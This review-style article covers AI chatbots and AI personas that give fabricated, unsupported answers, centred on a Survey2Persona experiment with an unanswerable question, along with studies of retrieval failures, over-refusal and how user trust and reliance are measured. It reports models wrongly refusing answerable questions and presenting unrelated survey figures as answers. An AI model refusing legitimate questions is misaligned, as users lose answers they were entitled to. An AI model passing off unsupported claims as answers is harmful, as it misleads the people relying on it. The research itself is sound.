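# User trust in fabricated answers from AI personas, and interface signals of model uncertainty

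## Fabricated answers, unanswerable questions and AI personas

A fabricated answer, which most researchers call a hallucination, is an answer from an AI system that reads as plausible but is false or unsupported by the system's data. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce such answers, including to questions they have no means of answering, and many users accept them. Researchers want to know when people believe these answers, and which changes to a chatbot or its interface help people notice them.

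In *You Always Get an Answer*, Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with AI personas based on a Pew Research survey of 10,260 people in the United States about their attitudes to AI. A system called Survey2Persona turned the responses into two characters, Linda and Mark, each representing a group of similar respondents, and participants questioned them in a chat window. One question was how the character felt about people using generative AI to write on social media, which the survey had not covered. One participant was nonetheless told that the group was unsure how well social media companies' software finds false information, and that 72% of the group wanted accurate decisions ahead of quick ones. Nothing in the reply addressed writing posts or indicated that the survey had no data on the question.

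### What makes an answer fabricated

The 72% may well be a correct figure from the survey, but the system implied, without support, that these figures answer the question. A participant who asks about writing posts and reads "unsure" can easily write down "not sure" as the group's view. Kaate and colleagues scored that as wrong because the survey had no item on writing posts, so it couldn't show that the group was unsure. Another participant was told more bluntly that the group was "not very familiar" with the practice and so had no strong opinion. There the system presented missing data as an attitude held by real people.

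Definitions of hallucination differ on whether output is judged by its truth or by its support in a source. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates factuality, whether a statement is correct, from faithfulness, whether it sticks to the material the system was given. A summary that says the US regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article correctly reports its approval in 2019, fails both tests. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides factuality errors into statements that contradict known facts and statements that look factual but cannot be verified. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, lean towards support, defining hallucination as plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy, evidence or decision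 at hand. That definition suits a customer service bot because the company's own rules determine the correct answer.

Support has to be part of the definition, because a guess can be true by luck. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the university wants, and whether the student's grade average is high enough. The assistant's reference material covers only the degree and the English score. If the assistant supplies a grade threshold anyway, Mohammadi counts the claim as unsupported even if the figure is correct. The student has no way to tell which parts of the answer came from the university.

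A fabricated answer differs from a lie, which requires a speaker who believes one thing and asserts another. Kaate and colleagues use the phrase "accidental misinformation". In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) do discuss honesty in models, but they judge it by observable output and make no claim about inner states. They consider whether a model asserts only what it has grounds for, qualifies what is doubtful and withholds the rest. By this standard, a model that is right most of the time can still do badly if it states its guesses in the same unqualified tone as its well-founded answers.

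An outdated answer differs from a fabricated one because it once had support. Someone can trace it to a document, date the document and replace it with a newer one. Both errors can occur when a user asks about something that happened after the model's training data ends. Asked about a recent mayoral election, a model might give an outdated answer by naming the previous mayor or a fabricated one by inventing a result.

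The remaining case is a true answer to a different question. On its own, such an answer is just irrelevant, and a reader who notices the change of subject loses only time. It becomes a fabricated answer when the system presents it as a reply to the question asked, as with the 72%.

### Questions with no answer to give

An unanswerable question is one that nobody could answer from the information the system has, so the right reply is that there is no answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets and sorted the datasets into six overlapping scenarios: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the model's information may be stale, the matter is subjective, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intent is unclear. In one example, a dog owner says the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and asks how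 much of the drug to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

Three situations matter most for fabricated answers.

- **No answer exists for anyone.** How many birds flew over Paris on a given day in 1800 is a question that no database will ever settle.
- **An answer exists, but the system's data lacks it.** Linda's opinion on AI-written posts belongs here. Pew could field the question next month and get a result.
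- **The question rests on a false premise.** A user asks who founded a company that never existed.

These questions need different replies. "I have no data on that" is the right answer to a question about Linda, and it prompts the user to look elsewhere. The same answer to a question about the imaginary company would leave the user believing that the company exists.

The boundaries between these categories are not settled. Şenol and colleagues built a set of 3,000 questions whose answers they describe as determinate but unavailable to the model. The questions cover events after the model's training data, obscure facts, values blanked out of a document, and details of invented people, places and organisations. Those about invented entities fit better under false premises, because no database, however large, could supply the founder of an invented organisation. The results suggest that noticing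 a gap in a supplied document and noticing a gap in learned knowledge are partly separate abilities. Of the 14 models compared, Amazon's Nova Pro came first on the blanked documents and tenth on the invented entities, while Claude 4 Sonnet came eleventh on the documents and first on the invented entities. Fourteen models are too few to establish how separate the two abilities are.

Whether a question is answerable also depends on which system is answering it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes earlier test collections for giving each question a single label for all models, even though models can fail on the same question for different reasons. A chatbot with the Pew data can't answer Linda's question, but it could easily do so with data from a survey that asked it.

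### Why a missing fact does not announce itself

A language model produces text by prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first phase of training, in which the model receives the opening of a book, an article or a forum thread and learns to predict what comes next. A shorter version, Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, compares the result to an "incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". To write a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

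This procedure is more capable than it sounds. Marks and colleagues point out that a model cannot reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without having learned multiplication, and that good prediction takes a great deal of factual knowledge. But the procedure produces a next fragment whether or not the relevant fact was in the training data, and it has no built-in step that looks the fact up and finds it missing. In the conversation with Linda, "The survey did not ask about that" is one possible continuation, and a sentence about false information online is another. Training and instructions determine which is more likely, and common ways of grading models favour the guess.

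In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question, then gives those passages to the model along with the question. Survey2Persona uses RAG to find survey items related to the user's message, attaches the percentages for the persona's group, and has the model answer in character from that material. Kaate and colleagues describe the design as a way to keep the conversation within the data, yet about half of their participants received a fabricated answer.

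Semantic search, which ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question, contributes to the problem because it always returns its top few, even when the collection doesn't contain the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast this with a web cache, which can report that a page is missing. Suppose a user asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. The search returns one passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another about an award the film won in 2019. Both passages are relevant, and the second includes a year, but neither gives his date of birth.

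Chen and colleagues gave 12 open models 300 questions with insufficient passages of this sort and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Each model still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of them. The models also refused up to 29.7% of another 300 questions whose passages did contain the answer. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A leading commercial model did better on a related task. When asked to judge the evidence, it rated sufficient passages above insufficient ones about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

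A model sometimes declines when its source material doesn't contain the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model instructed to answer only from the supplied context. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined in all 147 runs, although it answered about 84% of the questions correctly without any passages. This may differ from Chen and colleagues' result because text on a wholly different subject gives a model nothing to build an answer from, while text that names the right film and director gives it a lot. The two tests used different models, so this is a guess, but it would also explain Linda's case. The Pew survey had plenty on AI and on social media, but not on the two together in the way the question required.

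Instructions can greatly reduce how often models make unsupported claims. Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on 30 cases in which the reference material covered some or all of a three-part question. Without guidance on how to use the material, the models made unsupported claims on 71% and 90% of the uncovered parts, respectively. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and point out what it did not cover cut the rates to 0% and 6%. One person wrote this small pilot, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the replies, including its own. When Mohammadi had a stronger model score the same replies, the rates still fell steeply, from 85% to 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 93% to 9% for Llama. The remaining errors were subtler, such as presenting a score of 6.5 as a flat requirement when, according to the material, "most programmes" require it.

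A system can also treat missing information as evidence that something did not happen. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a system that searched for fundraising in 2018, found passages about 2018 that didn't mention fundraising, and answered as if none had taken place. The same error occurred with the group that was "not very familiar" with AI-written posts.

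### Three things people mean by "AI persona"

Linda is a persona in the product designer's sense, which *Using AI for User Representation* (2025) defines as a fictitious representation of users that draws on real data about a population. Such personas used to be documents. *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (2025) distinguishes personas that an AI system writes up as a static description from those it acts out in conversation. If a printed profile doesn't mention social media writing, readers can see that the information is missing, but a persona that chats can answer a question about it anyway.

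Designers know that AI personas can fabricate answers. *PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes a persona system that searches real customer posts at every turn, cites its sources and declines to answer when the posts contain nothing relevant. The 14 professionals who tried it liked those features, but Truss did not check the replies against what customers actually thought.

"Persona" can also mean the personality of a general assistant, which does not represent anybody. After the prediction phase, developers train the model further to answer as one helpful, well-informed character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) uses "persona" for a chatbot's overall character, including its tone and preferences, and notes that most products use a single friendly, helpful one. Persona in this sense includes warmth, politeness and self-assurance.

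The remaining use is an assigned role, where a user or developer instructs the model to act as someone in particular. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) gives the example "Take on the role of a clinician", and *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) mentions judges, nurses and school tutors. The instruction changes the model's manner and focus but doesn't give it patient records or medical training.

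Assigned roles and assistant personality blend. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters and compared the models' internal activity across them. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the default Assistant. When told to be a lawyer or a researcher, the models typically took on the role but still described themselves as AI, so a user getting legal advice was still dealing with the Assistant.

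This distinction determines what a fabricated answer gets wrong. A fabricated reply from Linda misreports what a group of real people think, and only the survey can correct it. A friendly assistant's fabricated answer about a medicine gets facts about the medicine wrong, and the friendliness affects only how willing people are to believe it. Giving the model the role of a doctor also implies expertise that it may not have.

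The experimental evidence is very uneven across these meanings. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies of how people respond to AI advice, and only the one by Kaate and colleagues uses a persona standing for a group. One other, by Pak and colleagues, varies a chatbot's politeness and so concerns assistant personality. The studies of warnings, highlighting and source links mostly use an ordinary assistant or search tool with no special character, so applying their results to Linda and Mark requires an inference. On assigned roles, *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites a healthcare study in which some groups of users felt more affection for a chatbot acting as a peer than for one acting as an expert. This finding concerns liking, which may not carry over to believing false answers.

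### Trust, reliance and the available guardrails

Trust is the user's attitude that the system's answers are dependable. Reliance is the behaviour of using an answer, whatever the user's attitude. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Trust and reliance do not always match. For example, a participant may find Linda's reply suspicious but write it down anyway because the form requires an answer.

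A guardrail, in this setting, is any feature that makes a user less likely to accept a fabricated answer. Some work on the system, so that fewer such answers reach the screen, and others work on the user's response to whatever does appear. Researchers have tested these kinds:

- declining to answer, where the system replies that it does not know or has no data;
- general warnings, the standing notice that the AI can make mistakes;
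- confidence displays, which put a number or label on how likely this particular answer is to be right;
- hedged wording, such as "I'm not sure, but" at the start of a reply;
- highlighting of the words or passages most likely to be wrong;
- sources, meaning citations or links beside the claims;
- checking tools that help the user test an answer against something else.

All of them can also cause good answers to be withheld or doubted. In Chen and colleagues' test, models wrongly refused up to 29.7% of answerable questions, even though the documents contained the answers. A warning that leads people to doubt Linda's answers about AI-written posts may also lead them to doubt her answers to questions the survey did ask.

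## The experiment that asked AI personas an unanswerable question

Kaate and colleagues had 54 people ask one of two AI personas, Linda or Mark, a question that neither could answer, then compared the persona's reply with what each person wrote down. More than half of those who got a fabricated answer wrote down a wrong answer. Although the paper doesn't say so explicitly, its published counts suggest that people whose persona admitted the missing data and then answered anyway did worse than people who got only the admission.

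### Survey2Persona and its survey

Survey2Persona is a web tool for designers that turns uploaded survey data into personas in real time (Salminen, Jansen and Jung, 2022). On their home page, the developers offer it for free and promise that users need no knowledge of statistics. They later added the chat window, which they liken to "having a focus group at your fingertips" in *Transforming Survey Data into Conversations*. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a real focus group can take unplanned questions, while a persona made from a finished survey has only the answers to the questions on the form.

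According to the Qatar Computing Research Institute's project page for *PersonaCraft*, 127 general users and 21 user experience professionals evaluated personas made with the method behind the tool. They gave the personas high ratings for clarity, completeness, fluency, consistency and credibility, but a fabricated answer could also do well on all five scales.

In the Pew data behind the experiment, Linda represents a group of respondents whose typical member is a woman aged 65 or over, and Mark a group whose typical member is a man between 30 and 49. Pew Research Center (2022) ran the survey in the first week of November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, so it didn't ask about chatbots that write posts. Pew did ask 5,153 people, about half of the sample, about driverless cars, facial recognition, and the programs that social media companies use to find false information. Most of the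 material for the fabricated answers came from that last topic.

### Seven questions, one without an answer

The team recruited participants by email at a computer science institute and ran sessions there and at a university. Of the 54 participants, 36 were researchers and 9 were engineers, and 46 had used chatbots before. *When Personas Talk to You* (Kaate, Salminen and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same sessions, reports that the institute's staff were generally knowledgeable about AI and that some had AI startups. If anything, this group should have been harder to fool than the public.

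Each participant played a software engineer or manager at an AI company that had bought the survey to learn about its customers. A fictitious supervisor wanted seven questions answered. Participants worked through the questions twice, once by chatting with one persona and once by searching a static profile of the other, and thought aloud as they went. Half started with the chat and half with the profile.

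Six of the seven questions came from Pew's questionnaire. Two were about driverless vehicles, three about facial recognition, and one about whether AI should decide which patients get medical treatment. The researchers added the seventh, about using generative AI to write on social media.

For that question the form offered five options:

- **Oppose:** the persona opposes the practice.
- **Not sure:** the persona has no settled view.
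- **Favor:** the persona supports it.
- **Refuse:** the persona declines to answer.
- **No answer:** the persona provides no information on the subject.

Only "No answer" was correct. Participants in the chat condition had no survey tables to consult, so the experiment tested how they interpreted a reply, not whether they would check it elsewhere.

### What the personas replied and what people wrote down

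Kaate and colleagues coded 28 of the 54 participants (52%) as having received a plausible but unsupported answer. Of those 28, 16 chose a wrong option, compared with 1 of the other 26. If fabrication had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The difference held for men and women separately, with 9 of 17 men and 7 of 11 women choosing a wrong option after a fabricated answer.

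The researchers also coded whether the persona mentioned that it had no data on the topic. It did so for 39 participants, 6 of whom answered wrongly. Of the 15 who were not told this, 11 answered wrongly.

Neither profession nor years of experience with chatbots or personas had a detectable effect on whether people got the question right. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help. Nearly everyone had used a chatbot, so there were few novices to compare with. Four of the five professional groups had only five or six members. Among participants who got no fabricated answer, only one got the question wrong, which left little variation to analyze.

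According to the companion paper, participants scored 71% across all seven questions with the chat persona and 84% with the static profile. In chat, they got the unanswerable question right 69% of the time, which puts their average on the other six at about 72%. So the unanswerable question was no harder than the rest. Participants also made many mistakes on questions the survey did answer, and some complained that the chat gave them a spread of percentages when they wanted the group's view.

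Fabrication on this one question therefore can't explain much of the chat persona's lower score. Even if every participant had answered it correctly from the static profile, the question would account for less than 5 of the 12 percentage points between the two formats.

Participants didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse in chat. Kaate and colleagues found no detectable difference in how confident people felt about the task, and most preferred the chat. One participant praised it because "Whatever I asked, it gave me the response". Another, working from Mark's static profile, reported finding everything except the item on AI-generated content. This participant could tell the information was missing because they had looked through the profile and not found it.

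### Combining the two tables

The main paper cross-tabulates participants' answers with the no-data statement in one table, and fabrication with the no-data statement in another. Neither table shows all three together, but the text reports that the only participant who answered incorrectly without receiving a fabricated answer had received a reply saying that the survey held no information on the topic.

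That person is therefore one of the six who went wrong despite a no-data statement. The other five must have received a fabricated answer along with the statement. All 11 errors without a statement must also have followed fabricated answers. The breakdown below is derived from the published counts and does not appear in the paper. The last column gives the range of true error rates compatible with each small group's results.

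| What the reply contained | Participants | Wrong | Share wrong | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated answer, no statement of missing data | 14 | 11 | 79% | 49–95% |
| Fabricated answer and a statement of missing data | 14 | 5 | 36% | 13–65% |
| Statement of missing data alone | 25 | 1 | 4% | 0–20% |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | n/a | n/a |

Participants who got a disclaimer with a fabricated answer made fewer errors than those who got only the answer, but many more than those who got only the disclaimer. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.016 for the difference between the two disclaimer groups and 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, for the difference between the two groups that got an answer. The paper concludes that almost all users answered correctly when the system disclosed its limits, but this combines the disclaimer-only group,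 which had a 4% error rate, with the group that also got an answer, which had a 36% error rate.

A plausible reason for the gap is that a reply saying only that the survey has no data leaves the reader with one sensible option on the form. When the reply also reports what the group thinks about a related topic, the reader has to decide which part counts as the answer, and the related part looks more like what the supervisor asked for. After a long reply, one participant concluded aloud, "so, they have no confidence, I would say." Another recognized that a similar reply didn't answer the question but was annoyed by the work this took, remarking that the persona knew only a sentence and a half and that "The rest was not needed."

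The wording of the disclaimer may also matter. In one reply, the persona first said that the survey responses "do not provide a clear indication" of the group's opinions, then gave figures on trust in social media companies. This wording is a poor way to describe a question the survey didn't ask, because it suggests that the survey found mixed views. A reader who takes it that way will tick "Not sure".

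### Reasons to hold this loosely

Whether a participant got a disclaimer depended on how the model happened to respond, and perhaps on how the participant typed the question, rather than on random assignment. Someone who asks precisely may get a more precise reply and may also read it more carefully, in which case the effect of careful reading would be mistaken for an effect of the disclaimer.

Follow-up questions create a similar problem because six participants asked about the topic more than once, and the tables count people, not replies. A participant who grew suspicious of a fabricated answer could have asked again and received a disclaimer, which would put them in the group that got both. This would make the combination look more protective than it is. One of the six asked whether the persona was for it, against it or had "no answer", and the persona repeated that it had no related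 survey item. Two of the six still got the question wrong.

The order of the tasks may have helped people too. Half of the participants searched a static profile for answers to the same seven questions before they opened the chat, so they had already failed to find an answer to the unanswerable one. That could have prepared them to pick "No answer" the second time, and the paper doesn't separate their results from those of people who started with the chat.

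The scoring of "Not sure" is a bigger worry. Several participants understood that the data was missing and still used that phrase. One said, "It has no specific information so I'm not sure." Another wavered between "not sure" and "no answer" while explaining that the persona had no data on the question. Anyone who reasoned this way and ticked "Not sure" was marked wrong, even though they hadn't believed anything false about Linda or Mark. "Refuse" was also a reasonable choice for someone whose persona had just declined to give an opinion. The paper doesn't report how the 17 wrong answers were divided among the four wrong options, so readers can't tell how many came from participants who accepted a fabricated answer.

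With groups this small, a few such cases would change the result. Suppose that two of the five people who went wrong after a disclaimer with an answer had ticked "Not sure" to mean "no data". If they were counted as correct, 3 of 14 people in that group would have gone wrong, against 1 of 25 with the disclaimer alone, and the p-value would rise from 0.016 to 0.12.

The difference between the extremes, 11 of 14 wrong with no disclaimer and 1 of 25 wrong with a disclaimer alone, is large enough to remain despite much of this. The position of the middle group is only a reasonable hypothesis. An experiment that randomly assigned three prewritten replies to a few hundred people would test it cheaply.

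These results also rest on one question put to one system, whose language model the paper doesn't name. Azem, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Interviewing AI-Generated Personas*, later tested Survey2Persona with a different survey, of 8,140 people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They made one persona per country and asked each about a workshop, a report and a Facebook privacy feature called "SocialShield", all of which the researchers had invented. All 16 personas correctly replied that they knew nothing of the workshop or the report. But six gave an opinion on the feature, including Oman's, which called it "a positive step".

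That makes 6 fabrications in 48 replies, or 12.5%, compared with 52% in the earlier experiment. The two rates measure different things, since the invented items are false premises and the question about AI-written posts concerned something real. Azem and colleagues suspect that personas are more likely to fabricate an answer when asked for an opinion on a subject close to the survey's own than when asked a yes-or-no question about attending or reading something. Linda and Mark were asked for that kind of opinion. But a single opinion question can't establish the pattern, and no users took part in this later test, so it doesn't show who would have believed Oman's reply.

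### When a reply counts as fabricated

The 52% figure depends on a coding rule that Kaate and colleagues applied inconsistently. In the methods section, they count a reply as a plausible answer only if it does not mention that the system couldn't answer. Yet half of the 28 replies they counted did mention it.

The reply to participant 56 is one of these. It began by saying that Linda doubts that the programs social media companies use to find false information work well, and that 72% of her group want accuracy put first. At the end, the persona admitted that "there are no specific survey responses related to the use of generative AI" in social media writing. The researchers list this as a hallucination, but the opening may accurately report a related part of the survey, and the ending is exactly what the persona should have told the user. The order and emphasis are wrong, because Linda seems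 to answer the question first and withdraws the answer at the end.

Participant 37 got a very similar reply. The persona said it was generally open to AI in decision-making, depending on the context, then added that no survey item covered AI-written posts. The paper presents this as an example of the system staying within its limits. Two careful coders could easily disagree about how to code both replies.

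The choice of definition changes both headline figures. Under the stricter definition in the methods section, the personas fabricated answers for 14 of 54 participants, or 26%, which is half the published rate. The people who received those answers were wrong 79% of the time, well above the published 57%.

The statistics in these replies trace back to real questions from Pew Research Center, which asked respondents how much control users have over what they see on social media, whether companies should favour quick or accurate decisions, and how much confidence people have that companies will judge false information appropriately. In the full results, 69% preferred accurate decisions, close to the 72% quoted for Linda's group. According to another reply, 60% of a persona's group felt that users have a little control. The figure for all respondents was 48%. A subgroup can differ from the whole,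 so these gaps don't show an error.

A persona can cite a real survey item and still get the number wrong. When Azem and colleagues checked their personas against the survey, the Tunisia persona put the share who thought privacy laws inadequate at around 55%, but the true figure was 37.63%.

### The guardrails the researchers propose

Kaate and colleagues end with recommendations for people who build persona systems:

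- **Notice of data limits.** Tell users, for example in a message before the session, that the persona draws on a limited set of data and can't answer reliably beyond it.
- **Warning before the session.** Tell users that the persona may hallucinate and that they should ask clarifying questions when a reply is unclear. They should also learn that a long, explanatory reply can be a sign of fabrication.
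- **Shorter answers.** Use code or instructions to keep replies brief by default.
- **A self-check.** Have the AI evaluate each reply before the user sees it, and rephrase any reply that isn't based on real data until it is.

Every participant used the same version of the system, with no advance warning, length limit or self-check, so the experiment did not test the effects of these measures.

The researchers support the first proposal by pointing to how well people did when the system disclosed its limits. But that disclosure appeared inside the reply and addressed the question the user had just asked. Users would have to remember a message shown before the session and work out which replies it applied to. Tests of standing warnings, which come later, are a better guide to how well such a message would work.

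The case for short replies is stronger, though indirect. The no-data replies that misled almost nobody were usually short, and participants repeatedly complained about long replies. But the longer replies also included material on other topics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content. A fabricated answer cut to one sentence, such as "we are not very familiar with it", would meet the length limit and might mislead just as many people. The next sections consider whether length and fluency are persuasive in themselves.

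The experiment shows a flaw in the self-check. A reply that quotes the 72% is based on real data, so it would pass a check for real data. The check would have to test whether the data answers the user's question, which is harder to judge. It would also have to allow the rephrasing to stop, because rephrasing can't produce a supported answer to a question the survey didn't cover. The only acceptable output in that case is a statement that there is no supported answer.

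### PersonaCite, a persona that can decline

PersonaCite, a later design that Truss developed at Adobe and described in 2026, lets personas decline to answer. AI models first sort customers' posts and other material, such as video transcripts, into topics and derive the personas from them. A persona searches the posts at every turn, and when it finds nothing relevant, it declines and tells the user which topics its data covers. A summary of the conversation links each claim to the posts behind it.

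Survey2Persona also searches its data at every turn. Truss's approach differs in its explicit rule to decline and its trail back to individual posts, which would let a user discover that a quoted opinion concerned something else. Truss also proposes a "provenance card" for each persona, a short document that lists where the data came from, how many people and messages are behind the persona, and where the gaps are. Participants could have learned from such a card for Linda that the survey predated the question.

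In a small, informal evaluation over three months, 14 professionals from fields such as design, product management and user research tried the system and discussed it in calls of 30 minutes to an hour. They valued the source links and the admissions of missing data. They remained wary of replies that went slightly beyond the evidence, and they asked for confidence scores. Truss calls the findings anecdotal. The study did not measure how often the personas declined to answer when they should have, how often they declined when the posts contained an answer, or whether users drew fewer false conclusions than they would have with an ordinary persona.

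Participants also consistently valued "reaction simulation", a feature that is hard to reconcile with the rule to decline. A designer shows the persona a mockup or a feature idea and asks what customers would think of it. One product manager liked being able to ask this "before anything is built". No customer can have posted about a product that doesn't exist yet, so the persona has to extrapolate from posts about other things, much as Linda did. A strict version of PersonaCite would decline most of these requests, and a lenient one would need some way to show the designer which parts of an answer come from customers' posts and which are the model's guesses.

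## Trust, reliance and checking, and how each is measured

The PersonaCite evaluation recorded professionals' opinions of the system but did not test whether they would catch a false reply. Many chatbot experiments have a similar gap between what they measure and what they conclude. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the field with this problem in mind and defined three things that studies tend to conflate.

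Scepticism is recognizing that a particular response may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification is checking the response against another source, whether or not the user finds an error. Reliance is using the answer. Trust differs from all three because a user can have it before seeing any particular answer.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish output-based scepticism, which starts from the answer, from category-based scepticism, which starts from the answer's subject. An output-based sceptic might notice that Linda's reply never mentions writing posts. A category-based sceptic might doubt any persona's opinion on a topic outside its survey, however sensible the reply sounds. None of the studies in the review compared riskier content with safer content, so nobody has properly tested category-based scepticism.

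All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance. Six also examine verification and two also examine scepticism, but none examines all three. The other ten examine reliance alone. The outcomes listed for the two scepticism studies do not show whether people doubted the answer. The table lists disagreement with the AI and decision accuracy for one study, and the accuracy of a purchase decision and depth of search for the other.

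This makes failures hard to diagnose. If a warning leaves reliance unchanged, users may have felt no doubt, felt doubt but not acted on it, or checked the answer and missed the error. Each case would need a different fix.

### How the four come apart

Trust can fall while reliance stays the same. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026), 26 NASA researchers and engineers edited AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration, with a chatbot to help. One interface linked the chatbot's sentences to passages in the papers. The other, PaperTrail, broke each answer into separate claims, matched them to claims in the papers and listed what the answer had left out. Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the plain links and 3.68 with PaperTrail. Reliance, scored as the similarity between the draft and the participant's final text, was 0.73 and 0.75 respectively, a difference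 that chance could easily explain. But that score counts changed words, so someone who corrected the one false figure in a draft would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing.

People also rely on systems they don't trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students, who rated teaching assistants as more credible than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. One student called AI "terrible at math" but used it because nobody else was available at two in the morning. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common this is, and "reliance" here means using the tool, which doesn't necessarily involve accepting a given answer.

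Survey results suggest that relying on AI without trusting it is widespread. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. KPMG's *Trust attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, while 66% of those asked about work relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Unless workers are much more trusting than everyone else, some of them use unchecked output from systems they would not say they trust.

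A lack of trust doesn't lead people to check, either. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute found in 2026 that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news and 4% regularly click through to the original sources. If both figures describe the same users, at least half of them neither express trust nor regularly click through to the sources.

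Doubt about a specific answer may not stop someone from using it either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's replies to 77 people. Some of those who relied on the chatbot most hesitated over a falsehood and then accepted it. The reverse happened with Linda and Mark, where everyone who got the question right after a fabricated answer rejected that answer without survey tables to check it against.

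A successful check can also reassure a user about a reply that doesn't answer the question. Linda's reply didn't answer it, but a user who looked up her 72% in the Pew survey would find a similar figure there.

### What the usual measures capture

Researchers usually measure trust with ratings after a task. Liu and colleagues used a seven-point questionnaire with items such as "I can trust the system" and "I am wary (Beware) of the system." Both items, including the one about wariness, measure attitudes to the system as a whole. A user could doubt one reply in ten and still rate the system as dependable, or rate it as suspicious without having doubted any particular reply. To measure scepticism, researchers have to ask about individual answers, but asking may prompt doubts the user would not otherwise have had.

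Chat logs capture only some of the checking that users do. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify the next user message after 489,283 chatbot replies from two public collections. Where the reply contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of users' messages asked for support or disputed the answer. The rest carried on without questioning it, and this group includes anyone who had checked in another browser tab. A user who types "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the question goes back to the system that made the claim. The 28.7% therefore measures visible questioning, and the rate of real verification could be higher or lower.

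The questioning was also concentrated in some conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the checkable replies. Such conversations were more than twice as common when the user first asked for technical help as when they first asked for writing. This may be partly because someone debugging a program finds out quickly whether the advice works.

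Reliance is measured in more ways than trust or checking, and those measures agree the least. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched their answer after seeing its advice. Both numbers are of little use unless we also know whether the advice was right. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which can rise even when people follow the AI blindly, if the AI is good.

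Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance because the person might have given the same answer alone. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments asked people to answer first, showed them the advice, and then let them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer already matches the AI's. However, people who ask a chatbot a factual question often have no first answer to compare, so the relevant measure for them is simply whether they accept what they are told.

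### Separating discernment from wariness

*H* is the share of right answers that users accept, and *F* is the share of wrong answers they accept. *F* measures overreliance, and 1 − *H* measures underreliance. A study that reports only *F* can make anything that discourages users from accepting answers look good, because users who reject every answer have an *F* of zero.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two rates into two more useful numbers. It supposes that each answer strikes the user as more or less plausible, and that the user accepts it if the plausibility exceeds some threshold. Right answers tend to seem more plausible than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. In the standard version both follow bell curves of equal width, and then:

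*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.90) is about 1.28. The distance between the centres of the two curves, *d′*, measures discernment, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The position of the threshold is *c*, which is positive for someone generally inclined to reject answers and negative for someone generally inclined to accept them.

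The figures below are invented. They compare users who see no warning, users who see a general warning, and users who see a signal that appears mainly on wrong answers.

| | No warning | General warning | Well-aimed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H*, right answers accepted | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| *F*, wrong answers accepted | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| *d′*, discernment | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.43 |
| *c*, readiness to reject | −0.77 | −0.35 | −0.57 |
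| Correct decisions if the AI is right 90% of the time | 85% | 78% | 87% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65% | 68% | 73% |

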